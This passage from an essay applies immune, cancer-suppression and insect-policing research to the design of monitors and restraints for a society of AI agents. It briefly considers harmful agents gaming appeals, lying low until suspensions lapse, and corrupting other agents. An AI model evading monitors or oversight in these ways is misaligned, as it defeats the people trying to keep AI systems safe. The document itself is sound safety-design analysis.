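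Loosening restraint for a short time may be enough. More than a third of the patients on both drugs stopped treatment because of side effects. Schadendorf and colleagues (2017) combined this trial with a smaller one and found that patients who had stopped for that reason during the first phase of treatment had tumour responses at least as often as the other patients (58% against 50%). Stopping early probably did not cause the better result, since a strong immune response can produce both side effects and tumour shrinkage.

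### Restraint in an oversight budget

The body uses part of its immune system to restrain its own immune cells. Regulatory T cells make up 5–10% of helper T cells, the T cells that direct other immune cells, and the thymus produces many more cells than it releases. Neither fact gives the share of oversight resources that should go to restraint, because neither measures energy. But the deaths of mice and children without working regulatory T cells show that the immune system needs restraint.

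In a society of AI agents, the resources spent restraining monitors would count towards the oversight share, because a society that knew all its agents were harmless would not need monitors in the first place. The safeguards below are based on analogies with the immune system, and these analogies are not evidence that the safeguards would work on AI agents.

The closest counterpart to the T cell's second signal is a rule that no monitor may shut an agent down without independent confirmation. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 tasks are harmful, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Suppose the society adds a second, equally accurate monitor and stops a task only if both flag it. The table shows how the result depends on the correlation between the two monitors' flags, among harmful tasks and among harmless ones.

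| Rule | Harmful tasks stopped | Harmless tasks stopped | Share of stopped tasks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Two monitors, independent | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Two monitors, correlation 0.1 | 8.2 | 11 | 43% |
| Two monitors, correlation 0.5 | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |

With independent monitors, the society stops 99 fewer harmless tasks and misses about one more harmful one. Even a slight correlation between the monitors removes much of this benefit. Two copies of the same AI model reading the same text would probably be highly correlated. A better second signal would come from a different source, such as missing funds or corrupted files in the system where the agent works. If the harm would be quick and irreversible, the first signal could justify a brief pause while the second monitor checks.

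Appeals would restrain a monitor somewhat as regulatory T cells restrain an immune attack, by letting a separate reviewer overrule it. The comparison is loose, because a cell under attack cannot appeal. Suppose the single monitor stops 100 harmless tasks and 9 harmful ones, blocking a harmless task wastes 1 unit of resources, and each appeal uses 0.1 units. If every stopped agent appeals and the reviewer releases 90% of the harmless tasks, the society recovers 90 units and uses about 11. If the reviewer also mistakenly releases 10% of the harmful tasks, 0.9 of them go ahead on average. Appeals are then worthwhile as long as a harmful task does less than about 88 units of damage. Harmful agents would also learn which arguments succeed, much as some pathogens activate regulatory T cells, so tasks that could do great damage would need a stricter appeal process or no appeals at all.

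A restriction on an agent would expire after a fixed time unless someone presented fresh evidence, much as T cells die off after an infection. Without expiry, wrongful restrictions would accumulate, as cases of incurable autoimmune disease do in a population. If a society wrongly suspended 100 agents a day and never reviewed them, 36,500 harmless agents would be idle after a year. If suspensions lapsed after a week, no more than about 700 would be idle at once. Expiry would also release any harmful agent that stayed quiet until its suspension ended, so the time limit should be longer for agents that could do more damage.

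## Policing one's own members: cancer suppression and insect colonies

Cancer and egg-laying by worker bees are closer parallels to the problem of internal oversight than infection is. Microbes come from outside the body and carry molecules that it does not make, whereas a harmful AI agent would usually be one of the society's own, built on the same kind of model as its neighbours and holding the same permissions. A cancer cell descends from a healthy cell of the same body and may differ from it by only a few mutations. A worker honeybee that lays her own eggs, instead of helping to raise the queen's, has the same mother as the workers around her.

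Cancer and egg-laying by worker insects respond differently to enforcement. Cancer begins with accidental mutations, which penalties don't make rarer. But in species where workers gain nothing by laying eggs, natural selection can make them lay less often.

### A monitor inside every cell

The protein p53 works inside each cell as one of the body's main defences against cancer. A second protein, Mdm2, normally keeps p53 scarce by marking it for destruction. Damaged DNA, or the growth signals typical of cancer, interrupt this process, and p53 builds up. According to *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer* (Carrasco‐Garcia, Moreno and colleagues, 2017), the effect depends on the type of cell and the severity of the stress. p53 can pause cell division while the cell repairs its DNA, stop the cell from ever dividing again, or make it kill itself.

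The weakness of this arrangement is that the mutations that make a cell dangerous can also disable its monitor. Junttila and Evan write in *p53 — a Jack of all trades but master of none* that virtually all cancers have lost either p53 or one of the pathways that work with it. Safeguards trained into an AI agent have the same weakness, since whatever corrupts the agent may corrupt them too.

### Strength and regulation

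In 2002, two teams reported mice with stronger p53 and got very different results. Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2002) explain in *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes* that they were trying to make a small change to one copy of the p53 gene but accidentally deleted the first part of it. The remainder apparently produces a fragment that makes the normal p53 from the other copy more active. In *'Super p53' mice exhibit enhanced DNA damage response, are tumor resistant*, García-Cao, García-Cao and colleagues (2002) instead added a complete extra copy under normal control, so Mdm2 could still hold back the additional p53 until damage appeared.

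| | Normal mice | Altered mice |
|---|---|---|
| Tyner and colleagues: mice with tumours | over 45% | 6% |
| Tyner and colleagues: median lifespan | 118 weeks | 96 weeks |
| García-Cao and colleagues: mice with tumours | 47% | 17% |
| García-Cao and colleagues: connective-tissue cancer after a carcinogen | 92% | 33% |
| García-Cao and colleagues: bladder cancer after a carcinogen | 83% | 67% |
| García-Cao and colleagues: early ageing | no | no |

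None of Tyner's 35 altered mice developed a life-threatening tumour, though two had small lung tumours. Their median lifespan was still 19% shorter than that of the 56 normal mice. (The paper prints 23%, which does not match its own figures.) The altered mice looked normal until they were a year old, but by 18 months almost all of them were losing weight and had hunched backs. At two years their livers, spleens and kidneys were 25–40% lighter than normal, their wounds healed slowly, and many died after a standard dose of anaesthetic. Tyner and colleagues suggest that overactive p53 made stem cells stop dividing too early, so the organs ran short of replacement cells. In terms of the oversight budget, the alteration almost eliminated losses from misses but caused a larger increase in losses from false alarms.

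The percentages for the mice with the extra copy come from Jackson Laboratory's *Strain Summary B6;CBA* and *Strain Summary B6;CBA-Tg(Trp53)1Srn*. The cancers in the 17% were all lymphomas. The four percentages for mice given carcinogens are all multiples of one-twelfth, so each group may have had only 12 mice, in which case the difference in bladder cancer is two animals. The fall in connective-tissue cancer is more convincing.

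The results suggest that regulation matters more than strength, because the extra copy added capacity that the cell used only when something was wrong, while Tyner's fragment seems to have kept p53 partly active in healthy cells. But the experiments differ in other ways. The teams used different strains of mice, and Tyner's deletion removed at least 20,000 letters of DNA next to the p53 gene, including part of the region around a neighbouring gene. Tyner's team also never detected the fragment in the animals' tissues.

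*Survival of irradiated recipient mice after transplantation of bone marrow* (Guest, Ilic and colleagues, 2015) reports that a later colony of Tyner's mice died as early as the originals but grew to about twice their weight and never developed hunched backs or wasted muscles. The short lifespan is therefore better established than the claim that overactive p53 speeds up ageing.

Studies of other altered mice mostly support the importance of regulation. Carrasco‐Garcia and colleagues describe a strain with a different shortened p53, which Mdm2 cannot control, that also resisted tumours and aged early. They also describe mice with extra, normally regulated copies of both p53 and the *Ink4/Arf* genes, one of which helps to activate p53. Those mice lived longer than normal ones, even excluding animals that died of cancer. Mendrysa, O'Leary and colleagues (2006), in *Tumor suppression and normal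 aging in mice with constitutively high p53 activity*, lowered the amount of Mdm2. Their mice had constantly higher p53 activity and fewer tumours, but did not age early. Some constant extra activity is evidently safe as long as the cell can still turn it down.

Normal regulation doesn't completely remove the trade-off. p53 has two common versions in people, and *The Guardian of the Genome Revisited* describes one, P72, as the weaker. *A polymorphism in the tumor suppressor p53 affects aging and longevity* compared mice with each version. Among mice that died of cancer, those with the weaker version had a median survival of 411 days, against 566 for those with the stronger. Among mice that died of other causes, those with the weaker version lived longer, with a median of 564.5 days against 438.

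For a society of agents, the mouse results suggest considering the total amount of enforcement separately from the amount that acts on agents that have done nothing wrong. A society might double its total enforcement with little loss to honest work if it kept enforcement against innocent agents close to zero.

### Whether policing grows with size

If every cell had the same small chance of turning cancerous, an elephant should get far more cancer than a mouse. The epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out in the 1970s that large species do not seem to get cancer nearly as often as expected, and biologists now call this Peto's paradox. The expectation does hold within a species. Lynch (2025) notes in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that taller people get more cancer than shorter ones.

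A simple model suggests how much better a large animal's cells need to be. Suppose a tissue has *n* stem cells, each of which divides *s* times in a lifetime. Every division has a probability *u* of mutating a particular gene, and a cell turns cancerous once it has mutations in *k* such genes. When the risk is small, the probability of cancer is roughly

*n*(*us*)ᵏ

This formula raises the mutation rate and the number of divisions to the power *k*, but not the number of cells. With *k* = 6, an animal with 1,000 times as many cells can have the same cancer risk if each division is about a third as likely to cause a mutation, because 3.2⁶ is about 1,000.

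Maciak and Michalak (2014) use a fuller version of this model in *Cell size and cancer*. Under the model, every whale would have colon cancer by age 90 if its cells were the same as a person's. If its cells divided half as often, its risk would fall into the human range. They argue that large animals have larger cells that divide more slowly, although nobody had measured how often the relevant cells divide in whales or people.

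The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents if a serious harm required several independent failures in one agent. A society that grew a thousandfold could then keep the number of serious incidents constant by making each failure about a third as likely. If a single failure were enough (*k* = 1), that failure would have to become a thousandth as likely.

Elephants may police their own cells better than people do. In 2015, Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported that African elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, the gene for p53, while people have one. After a dose of radiation, elephant blood cells were about twice as likely as human ones to self-destruct. The team estimated that around 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11–25% of people.

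Biologists are not sure how much of this protection comes from the extra copies. All but one are shortened duplicates that lack the original gene's control regions, and biologists have not settled how many of them work. *Peto's Paradox* likens the elephant's genome to that of García-Cao's mice, but those mice received a complete gene with its normal controls. Whales are larger still and have no such set of duplicates. Bowhead whales seem to rely on unusually accurate DNA repair, which prevents harmful cells from arising instead of destroying them afterwards.

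Biologists also disagree about whether the paradox exists. *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that larger species do get more cancer. The study covered 263 species of amphibians, birds, mammals and reptiles, according to ScienceAlert. The researchers also concluded that birds and mammals evolved tighter control of cell growth as their body size changed, which kept cancer below what their size would otherwise have produced.

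Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that Butler's team had misunderstood Peto, who predicted that risk should rise with the number of cells. Simons (2025) likewise argues in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale* that a small rise in cancer risk with body size leaves the puzzle intact, because the simple prediction is an enormous rise. The two sides differ little on what matters for sizing an oversight budget. Both accept that cancer risk rises much less with body size than the number of cells does, and so that the cells of large animals must be safer or better policed.

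This evidence doesn't show what share of its energy an elephant spends on suppressing cancer. Maintaining extra copies of a gene takes almost no energy, and most of the energy probably goes to replacing the cells that p53 kills. Neither the elephant's genes nor the concentration of immune cells in blood, which changes little with body size, is a reason to think that a larger society must spend a larger share of its resources on policing.

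### Worker policing

In ants, bees and wasps, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males, so workers that never mate can still lay eggs that grow into sons. Most workers raise the queen's offspring instead, partly because their nestmates stop them from reproducing. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* distinguishes two forms of this worker policing: attacking workers whose ovaries have become active, and destroying the eggs they lay.

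Francis Ratnieks worked out in 1988 why workers might do this. A worker's relatedness is 1/2 to her own son and 1/4 to a son of the queen. It is 3/8 to the son of a full sister and 1/8 to the son of a half-sister, who has a different father. If the queen has mated equally with *m* males, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is

(1/*m*)(3/8) + (1 − 1/*m*)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4*m*)

A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is less than 1/4, her relatedness to the queen's sons, whenever the number of males the queen mates with, *m*, is more than 2. Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, and at *m* = 10 the average is 0.15. Each worker would gain most from raising her own sons, but she gains more from the queen's sons than from those of other workers, so natural selection favours workers that prevent one another from laying.

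Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher tested this in *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989) by placing male eggs laid by workers and by queens in honeybee colonies. After a day, about 2% of the workers' eggs were left, compared with about 60% of the queens'. As a detector of workers' eggs, the colony had a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of at least 60%, probably higher, since some of the queens' eggs may have disappeared because the researchers had handled them. Later estimates put workers' eggs at about 7% of the male eggs in a normal colony, but only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

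Insect colonies police themselves with little effort. Police workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which recovers most of the nutrients, and they need no central authority to direct them. An AI society could police itself this way if agents had access to one another's work and each stood to lose from the others' misconduct.

Relatedness may not be the whole explanation. A worker that lays eggs does less work for the colony, so policing could benefit the colony simply by keeping everyone working. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* calls this the efficiency hypothesis and says biologists had mostly neglected it. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), a summary of that research, concludes that workers police to increase the colony's efficiency and not purely because of relatedness. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks replied in 2006 with a larger comparison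 of species, which found that workers produced fewer of the males in species where relatedness predicted policing. Relatedness and efficiency probably both contribute.

Policing can also fail when an offender's eggs pass as the queen's. Around 1990, beekeepers in South Africa moved Cape honeybees into the territory of another subspecies. Descendants of a single Cape worker now live as parasites in that subspecies' colonies. They lay eggs that produce more females like themselves, and the host workers often fail to tell these eggs from the queen's. The parasites do little work, and their host colonies dwindle and die. Like the pathogens that evolve to resemble their hosts, the parasites have been selected to escape detection, but they resembled their hosts much more closely from the start.

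### How enforcement lowers the base rate

In a second paper from 2006, *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee and nine species of wasp. They estimated how effectively workers in each species destroyed one another's eggs and what proportion of workers tried to lay. Fewer workers tried to lay in species with more effective policing. Shared interests also made a difference. Policing usually lapses in colonies that have lost their queen, and in those colonies fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related.

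Ten species make a small sample, and the comparison doesn't prove that policing caused the restraint. Chemical signals from the queen also suppress workers' ovaries, and policing may work better when it has fewer eggs to find. Still, the result is what a simple calculation predicts. Suppose laying an egg takes effort *c*, a surviving egg is worth *g* to the worker, and other workers destroy a fraction *q* of such eggs. Laying pays only if

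(1 − *q*)*g* > *c*

With *g* = 10 and *c* = 1, laying leaves a worker worse off once policing destroys more than 90% of the eggs. If nestmates also attack the layer whenever they find an egg, doing her harm *s*, laying leaves her worse off once *q* exceeds (*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *s*). With *s* = 8, this threshold is only 50%. Heavier penalties can therefore replace some monitoring, but they also harm anyone the monitors wrongly accuse.

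Deterrence in bees works through natural selection and doesn't require a bee to calculate the consequences of laying eggs. Over many generations, workers that wasted effort on doomed eggs left fewer descendants than workers that helped raise relatives. Deterrence could act within one lifetime in people, and perhaps in some AI agents, if they can predict the consequences and care about them.

The threshold formula leaves out deterrence because it treats the probability of a threat as fixed. Take the earlier monitor, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 tasks would be harmful without it.

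| | Harmful tasks attempted | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that doesn't deter | 100 | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| Monitor that deters 90% of attempts | 10 | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8% |

The second row is the example from the start. The monitor prevents 99 of the 100 harmful tasks that would happen without it. It hardly seems worth running if judged only by its catches, because it stops 9 harmful tasks and raises 100 false alarms. A society that looked only at the low base rate would conclude from the formula that it should relax the monitor, and harmful attempts would then return.

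We can't tell from the number of catches whether a monitor deters misconduct or just watches agents who were harmless anyway. An AI civilization could test this by reducing monitoring in a few randomly chosen low-stakes places, telling the agents there, and auditing their work thoroughly afterwards. If attempts at misconduct rise, the monitor was deterring them.

### Guard bees and the acceptance threshold

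Honeybees also have to tell members of the colony from outsiders that look the same. When flowers are scarce, foragers from other colonies try to steal honey, and heavy robbing can empty a weak hive. Guards at the entrance inspect arriving bees with their antennae and turn away those whose scent does not match the colony's. Scents overlap between colonies, so guards sometimes admit robbers or reject nestmates.

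Hudson Kern Reeve modelled this problem in *The Evolution of Conspecific Acceptance Thresholds* (1989). A guard compares each arrival with a template of how nestmates smell and admits it if the difference is below a threshold. As with an immune response, the best threshold depends on how common the threat is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Suppose, for illustration, that the differences in scent follow two bell curves of equal width whose averages are two standard deviations apart. Let *i* be the fraction of arrivals that are robbers, *A* the harm of turning away a nestmate and *D* the harm of admitting a robber. Measured in standard deviations from the nestmates' average, the best threshold is

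1 + ½ ln[(1 − *i*)*A*/(*iD*)]

If admitting a robber does ten times as much harm as rejecting a nestmate, the best policy changes a great deal as robbing increases.

| Arrivals that are robbers | Nestmates turned away | Robbers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 44% |
| 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 20% | 29% | 93% |

Guard bees shift in the direction that Reeve's model predicts. Downs and Ratnieks (2000) watched guards through a season as robbing and the nectar supply varied. When nectar was plentiful and few outsiders tried to enter, guards admitted almost every bee, including those from other colonies. As nectar ran short and robbing increased, they rejected more outsiders and more nestmates. Margaret Couvillon and colleagues later showed that a sudden wave of intruders can quickly make guards stricter, without a change of season.

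Adjusting the threshold can greatly reduce a colony's losses. With the numbers in the table, a colony that kept its relaxed threshold when robbers rose from 1% to 20% of arrivals would lose about three times as much as one that adjusted. A colony that kept its strict threshold after the robbers had gone would lose about four times as much as necessary, nearly all of it from rejecting its own foragers. An AI society would similarly do better to adjust its thresholds to a current estimate of the threat than to keep them fixed.

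The number of guards can give a rough idea of how much labour this kind of checking takes. In *Tetragonisca angustula*, a stingless bee from Central and South America, guards are a distinct class of worker, about 30% heavier than foragers. Christoph Grüter and colleagues (2012) found that they make up about 1–2% of the colony. This figure counts workers rather than energy, and it covers defence at the entrance but not the policing of eggs inside. A guard also needs only a moment to check each arrival, whereas a monitor of AI agents may have to follow a whole task.

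## Constant defence, defence on demand, or tolerance

An animal needs a way to deal with threats as well as a threshold for responding to them. It can maintain a constant defence, such as stomach acid, build one on demand, such as T cells, or tolerate the pathogen and limit the harm. In a society of AI agents, monitors that read every action are a constant defence, investigations that begin only after a flag are a defence on demand, and backups and limited permissions are forms of tolerance.

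### How common and how lasting the threat is

*Diversity of immune strategies explained by adaptation to pathogen statistics* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2016) models which kind of defence makes a population grow fastest in the long run. From one generation to the next, a pathogen appears with probability α and disappears with probability β. It is therefore present for a fraction α/(α + β) of the time, and its timescale is −1/ln(1 − α − β) generations. If α and β are both 0.1, the pathogen is present half the time and its timescale is about 4.5 generations. If both are 0.4, it is still present half the time, but its timescale is only 0.6 generations, so knowing that it is present now barely helps predict whether it will be present in the next generation.

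The model has three costs. When the pathogen is present, an undefended organism bears the cost of infection, and a defended one bears a smaller cost of defended infection. When the pathogen is absent, a defended organism bears the standing cost of its protection, and an undefended one bears no cost. The model subtracts each cost from the natural logarithm of the number of offspring, so a cost of 1 leaves an organism with e^(−1), or 37%, of the offspring it would otherwise have.

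A higher standing cost buys a lower cost of defended infection. In the main example, infection costs 3, and the other two costs follow the curve

standing cost = (1.8 − *d*)/(*d* − 0.2)

where *d* is the cost of defended infection. At one end of the curve, defence on demand has no standing cost and *d* is 1.8. At the other end, constant defence costs 1 whether or not the pathogen is present.

With these values, when a pathogen comes and goes quickly, the best policy is for every organism to have the same defence. The average cost of that defence is *d* multiplied by the fraction of time the pathogen is present, plus the standing cost multiplied by the fraction of time it is absent.

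| Time the pathogen is present | No defence | On demand | Constant | Lowest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 (on demand) |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 (on demand) |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.86 (in between) |
| 80% | 2.40 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 (constant) |

Defence on demand is best for a pathogen that is present less than 38% of the time, and constant defence for one that is present more than 71% of the time. Between those figures, the organism does best with a moderate standing defence that it can strengthen. Mayer and colleagues compare this middle strategy to natural killer cells, innate immune cells whose numbers change with the infections an animal has had. The costs in the example are far higher than most real ones, but when they halved all the costs, or raised them by half, the boundaries moved but the three strategies stayed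 in the same order.

If a threat lasts for several generations, its presence now is a good predictor of its presence later, so protection that offspring can inherit becomes more useful. For threats that are lasting and rare, the best strategy in the model is to acquire protection through exposure to the pathogen and pass it on to offspring. Many bacteria do this with CRISPR, a system that stores fragments of a virus's DNA in their own genome. For threats that are lasting and common, the best strategy is for some members of the population to gain or lose protection at random, as some bacteria do by switching off the surface molecules that viruses attach to. A particular strain of virus rarely lasts as long as a human generation, which may be why children inherit the ability to develop adaptive immunity rather than their parents' collection of T cells.

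For an AI monitor, the closest equivalent of a generation is the time between versions. An attack that keeps working for several versions justifies building a permanent check into the next one. If attacks change faster than the monitors do, the society would do better to put its resources into finding and blocking new attacks quickly.

In simulations with fewer than about 1,000 organisms, the best strategies included more random variation in who was protected, because a small population can die out if everyone in it has the wrong defence. A society that used copies of one monitor everywhere would have the same weakness, however many copies it ran. The model's pathogens come and go regardless of what their hosts do, but real attackers who study a society's defences would make a fixed strategy less effective than the model suggests.

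### From no defence to constant defence

A follow-up paper, *Transitions in optimal adaptive strategies for populations in fluctuating environments* (Mayer, Mora and colleagues, 2017), derives exact boundaries between strategies when a threat's presence in one generation is independent of its presence in the last. It uses "tolerance" to mean having no protection at all, which is different from disease tolerance. Having no protection is never best in the example above because defence on demand uses no resources while the pathogen is away, whereas real defences on demand always need something in reserve.

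Suppose that the standing cost can never be lower than 0.05. Going without defence is then best as long as the probability that the pathogen is present is below

*f*ᵢ(1 − *f*ₛ)/(*f*ₔ − *f*ᵢ*f*ₛ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the number of offspring of an undefended, infected organism, *f*ₔ that of a defended, infected one, and *f*ₛ that of a defended one with no pathogen around. All three are fractions of the number a healthy, undefended organism would have. On the same curve, they are 0.050, 0.178 and 0.951, which gives a boundary of 1.9%. Similar calculations give the other boundaries.

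| Probability that the pathogen is present | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| below 1.9% | no defence |
| 1.9% to 6.6% | defence on demand in part of the population |
| 6.6% to 41% | defence on demand in everyone |
| 41% to 71% | moderate standing defence in everyone |
| above 71% | constant defence in everyone |

The strategy in the second row is a form of insurance. A generation of infection would leave a completely undefended population with 5% of its usual offspring, and it would need a long time to recover. Protecting some members prevents the worst collapse and takes fewer resources to maintain than protecting all of them.

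This order depends on how well a late response works. If defence on demand is much less effective than constant defence, it is never the best strategy. As the threat becomes more common, the best strategy then goes from no defence, to constant defence in part of the population, to constant defence in everyone. When an AI agent leaks a secret, a late response cannot undo the harm, so the society has to check for leaks beforehand or accept the loss. But an agent that wastes computing time does its harm gradually, so an investigation can stop it partway.

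Defence on demand also needs a trigger. In the model, a defended organism responds whenever the pathogen is present, without having to detect it. An AI society would need staged monitoring, with at least the simple check running all the time. Its defence on demand would therefore use some resources even when nothing is wrong, and the amount would depend partly on how efficiently it can monitor for problems.

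### Measuring tolerance in mice

Disease tolerance is an alternative to attacking the pathogen, whether constantly or on demand. Biologists had little firm evidence that animals of the same species differ in tolerance until Råberg, Sim and Read tested mice with malaria (*Disentangling genetic variation for resistance and tolerance to infectious diseases in animals*, 2007).

A healthy infected animal may be tolerant, or it may have few parasites. To separate the two, the researchers used 152 mice from five inbred strains. They infected each mouse with one of three varieties of *Plasmodium chabaudi*, a rodent malaria parasite, or left it uninfected. They weighed the mice and took blood daily from day 5 to day 15. Malaria destroys red blood cells, so each mouse's lowest red-cell count and lowest weight showed how ill it became. The highest density of parasites in its blood showed how well it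 resisted infection.

For each strain, the researchers plotted the severity of illness against the density of parasites. The shallower the slope of the line, the less harm additional parasites do, and the more tolerant the strain. Each mouse provides only one point, so this method measures the tolerance of a strain and not of an individual. It also excludes differences unrelated to infection, because a strain that is frailer even without parasites has a line at a different height, but not a steeper one.

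The slopes differed between strains by much more than chance would explain. The strains that held parasites to the lowest densities also sickened more with each increase in density. The ranking of the five strains by resistance was the exact reverse of their ranking by tolerance, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. Råberg and colleagues suggest that a more aggressive immune response controls parasites better but does more collateral damage, though they did not test this. A quarter of the infected mice died or had to be killed, and the main analysis of tolerance left out mice that had not begun to recover, so it mostly describes survivors.

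Later work has not found the same trade-off everywhere. *Coupling between tolerance and resistance for two related Eimeria parasite species* found that eight groups of mice infected with the gut parasite *Eimeria ferrisi* differed in resistance but not detectably in tolerance, and found no link between the two. *Why breed disease-resilient livestock, and how?*, a review of plant and animal studies, found that the relationship varies considerably with the host and the pathogen. An AI society therefore need not assume that better monitoring would make it less able to withstand the harm that monitoring misses.

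An AI society could measure its own tolerance in a similar way. It could run drills in a copy of its systems with one, ten and then a hundred deliberately harmful agents, and plot the damage against their number. The slope would be the harm each additional agent does when nobody stops it. Comparing the slopes with and without a backup system would show how much protection it provides.

### Why a host might tolerate a pathogen

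Read, Graham and Råberg (2008), in *Animal Defenses against Infectious Agents*, argue that attacking a pathogen is not always the best defence, because it uses resources, damages the host's own tissue and favours pathogens that can evade the attack. A pathogen gains nothing by evading tolerance, because tolerance does not reduce its numbers. A tolerant host may therefore keep its advantage for longer than a resistant one, which has to keep up with new ways around its defences.

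*How to Live with the Enemy* (Råberg, 2014) gives the example of simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV that multiplies readily in both macaques and sooty mangabeys. Infected macaques develop AIDS, but sooty mangabeys, whose species has lived with the virus for much longer, stay healthy even with large amounts of it in their blood.

Tolerance can hide harm as well as prevent it. Råberg also describes a study of wild field voles in which adult males with more parasites seemed tolerant because they were in no worse physical condition, but they were putting less into reproduction. Similarly, anyone judging an AI service only by whether it stayed online could miss that it was using more and more of its capacity to restore corrupted work.

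According to Read and colleagues, some biologists argue that tolerance suits common but mild infections, while resistance suits rare but severe ones. This makes sense for AI agents too. If thousands of agents make small, reversible mistakes every day, undoing the mistakes may take fewer resources than investigating each one. But no backup can restore people killed in a chemical plant failure, so the society would need to prevent that harm.

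The same mechanism can provide resistance to one threat and tolerance of another. Read and colleagues report that Janelle Ayres and David Schneider tested seven species of bacteria on fruit flies with a mutation in one immune gene. The mutation let some species multiply and kill the flies sooner, but it reduced the numbers of other species and made the flies more likely to survive them. Similarly, limited permissions provide tolerance by containing the damage from an agent that turns harmful, and they can also provide resistance by keeping that agent from corrupting others.

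### When a tolerant host spreads the threat

A tolerant host can stay infected, and so infect others, for longer than one that clears the pathogen or dies. Sokolov, Boots and Bartlett (2025), in *Avoiding the tragedies of parasite tolerance in Darwinian beekeeping*, describe three "tragedies of tolerance" that can follow. First, infection becomes more common. Second, the pathogen can evolve to multiply faster, because doing so no longer kills its host. Third, the faster-growing pathogen is more dangerous to neighbours that are not tolerant.

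If tolerance lets an infection spread, the extra infections can cancel its benefit even for the tolerant population. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 animals are infected and 10% of the infected animals die, which is 20 deaths. If tolerance lowers that death rate to 4% but infections rise to 600, there are 24 deaths.

Tolerance in one host can leave its neighbours worse off. Grey squirrels tolerate squirrelpox, which kills red squirrels. After people brought grey squirrels to Britain, the greys displaced the native reds. Sokolov and colleagues fear something similar in honeybees. Mites called *Varroa* spread viruses among honeybees, which pass them to wild bees at shared flowers. Some beekeepers breed from whichever colonies survive without treatment, which may produce bees that live with large numbers of mites and so spread more virus. Others count the mites and do not breed from colonies above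 a set limit, which favours resistance.

An AI society would face the same choice as the beekeepers. If it kept whichever groups of agents continued to meet their targets, it might select groups that work well despite having corrupted members, and those members could corrupt agents elsewhere. As well as measuring lost output, it would need to count corrupted agents, even in groups whose output was fine.

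Evidence from mice and from models supports the concern. Some mice infected with *Salmonella* become superspreaders, which shed large numbers of bacteria but show no symptoms. In *Salmonella-superspreader hosts require gut regulatory T cells to maintain a disease-tolerant state* (2025), Di Luccia, Massis and colleagues removed these mice's regulatory T cells, which restrain immune attack. The mice developed more gut inflammation and fewer survived, but the *Salmonella* persisted as before. The regulatory T cells had been protecting the mice while helping the bacteria reach others. *Superspreading and the evolution of virulence* presents a model in which pathogens evolve to be more harmful when the hosts that spread them most are also the most tolerant.

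But tolerance does not always increase spread. House finches in North America catch a bacterial eye infection, largely at bird feeders. Henschen, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *Host Disease Tolerance Predicts Transmission Probability for a Songbird Pathogen*, infected finches from Alabama and Arizona. For a given number of bacteria, Alabama finches tend to have milder eye disease than Arizona finches. Each infected bird shared a cage and a feeder with a healthy bird from California for up to 28 days. The more tolerant birds were less likely to infect their cagemates. Swollen, runny eyes leave bacteria on feeders, so having milder eye disease also reduced transmission.

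Whether tolerance is safe for an AI society therefore depends on how the society achieves it. Backups repair damage but don't stop the agent that caused it from passing harmful instructions to others. Limited permissions can reduce both damage and spread if they restrict what an agent can change and whom it can instruct. Who bears the harm from spread also matters. Walsman, Lambe and Stephenson (2024), in *Associating with kin selects for disease resistance and against tolerance*, modelled guppies and their parasites and found that living among relatives favours resistance, because an infected fish that limits transmission protects its own kin. A society that sets one policy for all its agents bears all the harm from spread, so it has a similar reason not to rely on tolerance alone.

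### How tolerance changes the oversight budget

Spending on tolerance (backups, reversible actions and limited permissions) falls outside the oversight share but changes how large that share should be. If each of *n* harmful acts does damage *b*, total losses are *nb*. Monitoring lowers *n* and tolerance lowers *b*. Halving either one halves total losses, but once the society has halved one, halving the other saves only a quarter of the original losses. Tolerance is therefore a substitute for monitoring, as training is.

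Tolerance also changes how likely an infection must be before a monitor should respond. With the hazards used earlier, this threshold was about 26%. If backups halved the harm from a missed infection, the threshold would rise to 42%. If pausing an agent instead of deleting it also halved the harm from a false alarm, the threshold would return to about 26%.

Like constant defence, backups use resources even when nothing goes wrong. But they work without identifying the harmful agent, and many also protect against ordinary bugs and hardware failures. A society should probably set up the backups it needs for those reasons first, then work out how much oversight the remaining danger justifies.

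### Where to put the defences

A society also has to decide which of its parts to protect most. Under McKey and Rhoades's optimal defence theory, an organism should most strongly defend the parts that are valuable and likely to be attacked. The likelihood of attack also determines whether a part should have constant defence or defence on demand. A part that insects attack often should always contain poison, while a part they rarely attack can start producing it after the first bite.

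Arthur Zangerl and Claire Rutledge tested this in 1996 in wild parsnip, whose flowers and fruits are often attacked by insects and whose roots rarely are. The flowers and fruits always contained high levels of poison and produced little more after damage, while the roots contained little until they were damaged and then produced much more. Mayer and colleagues' model predicts the same pattern for common and rare threats.

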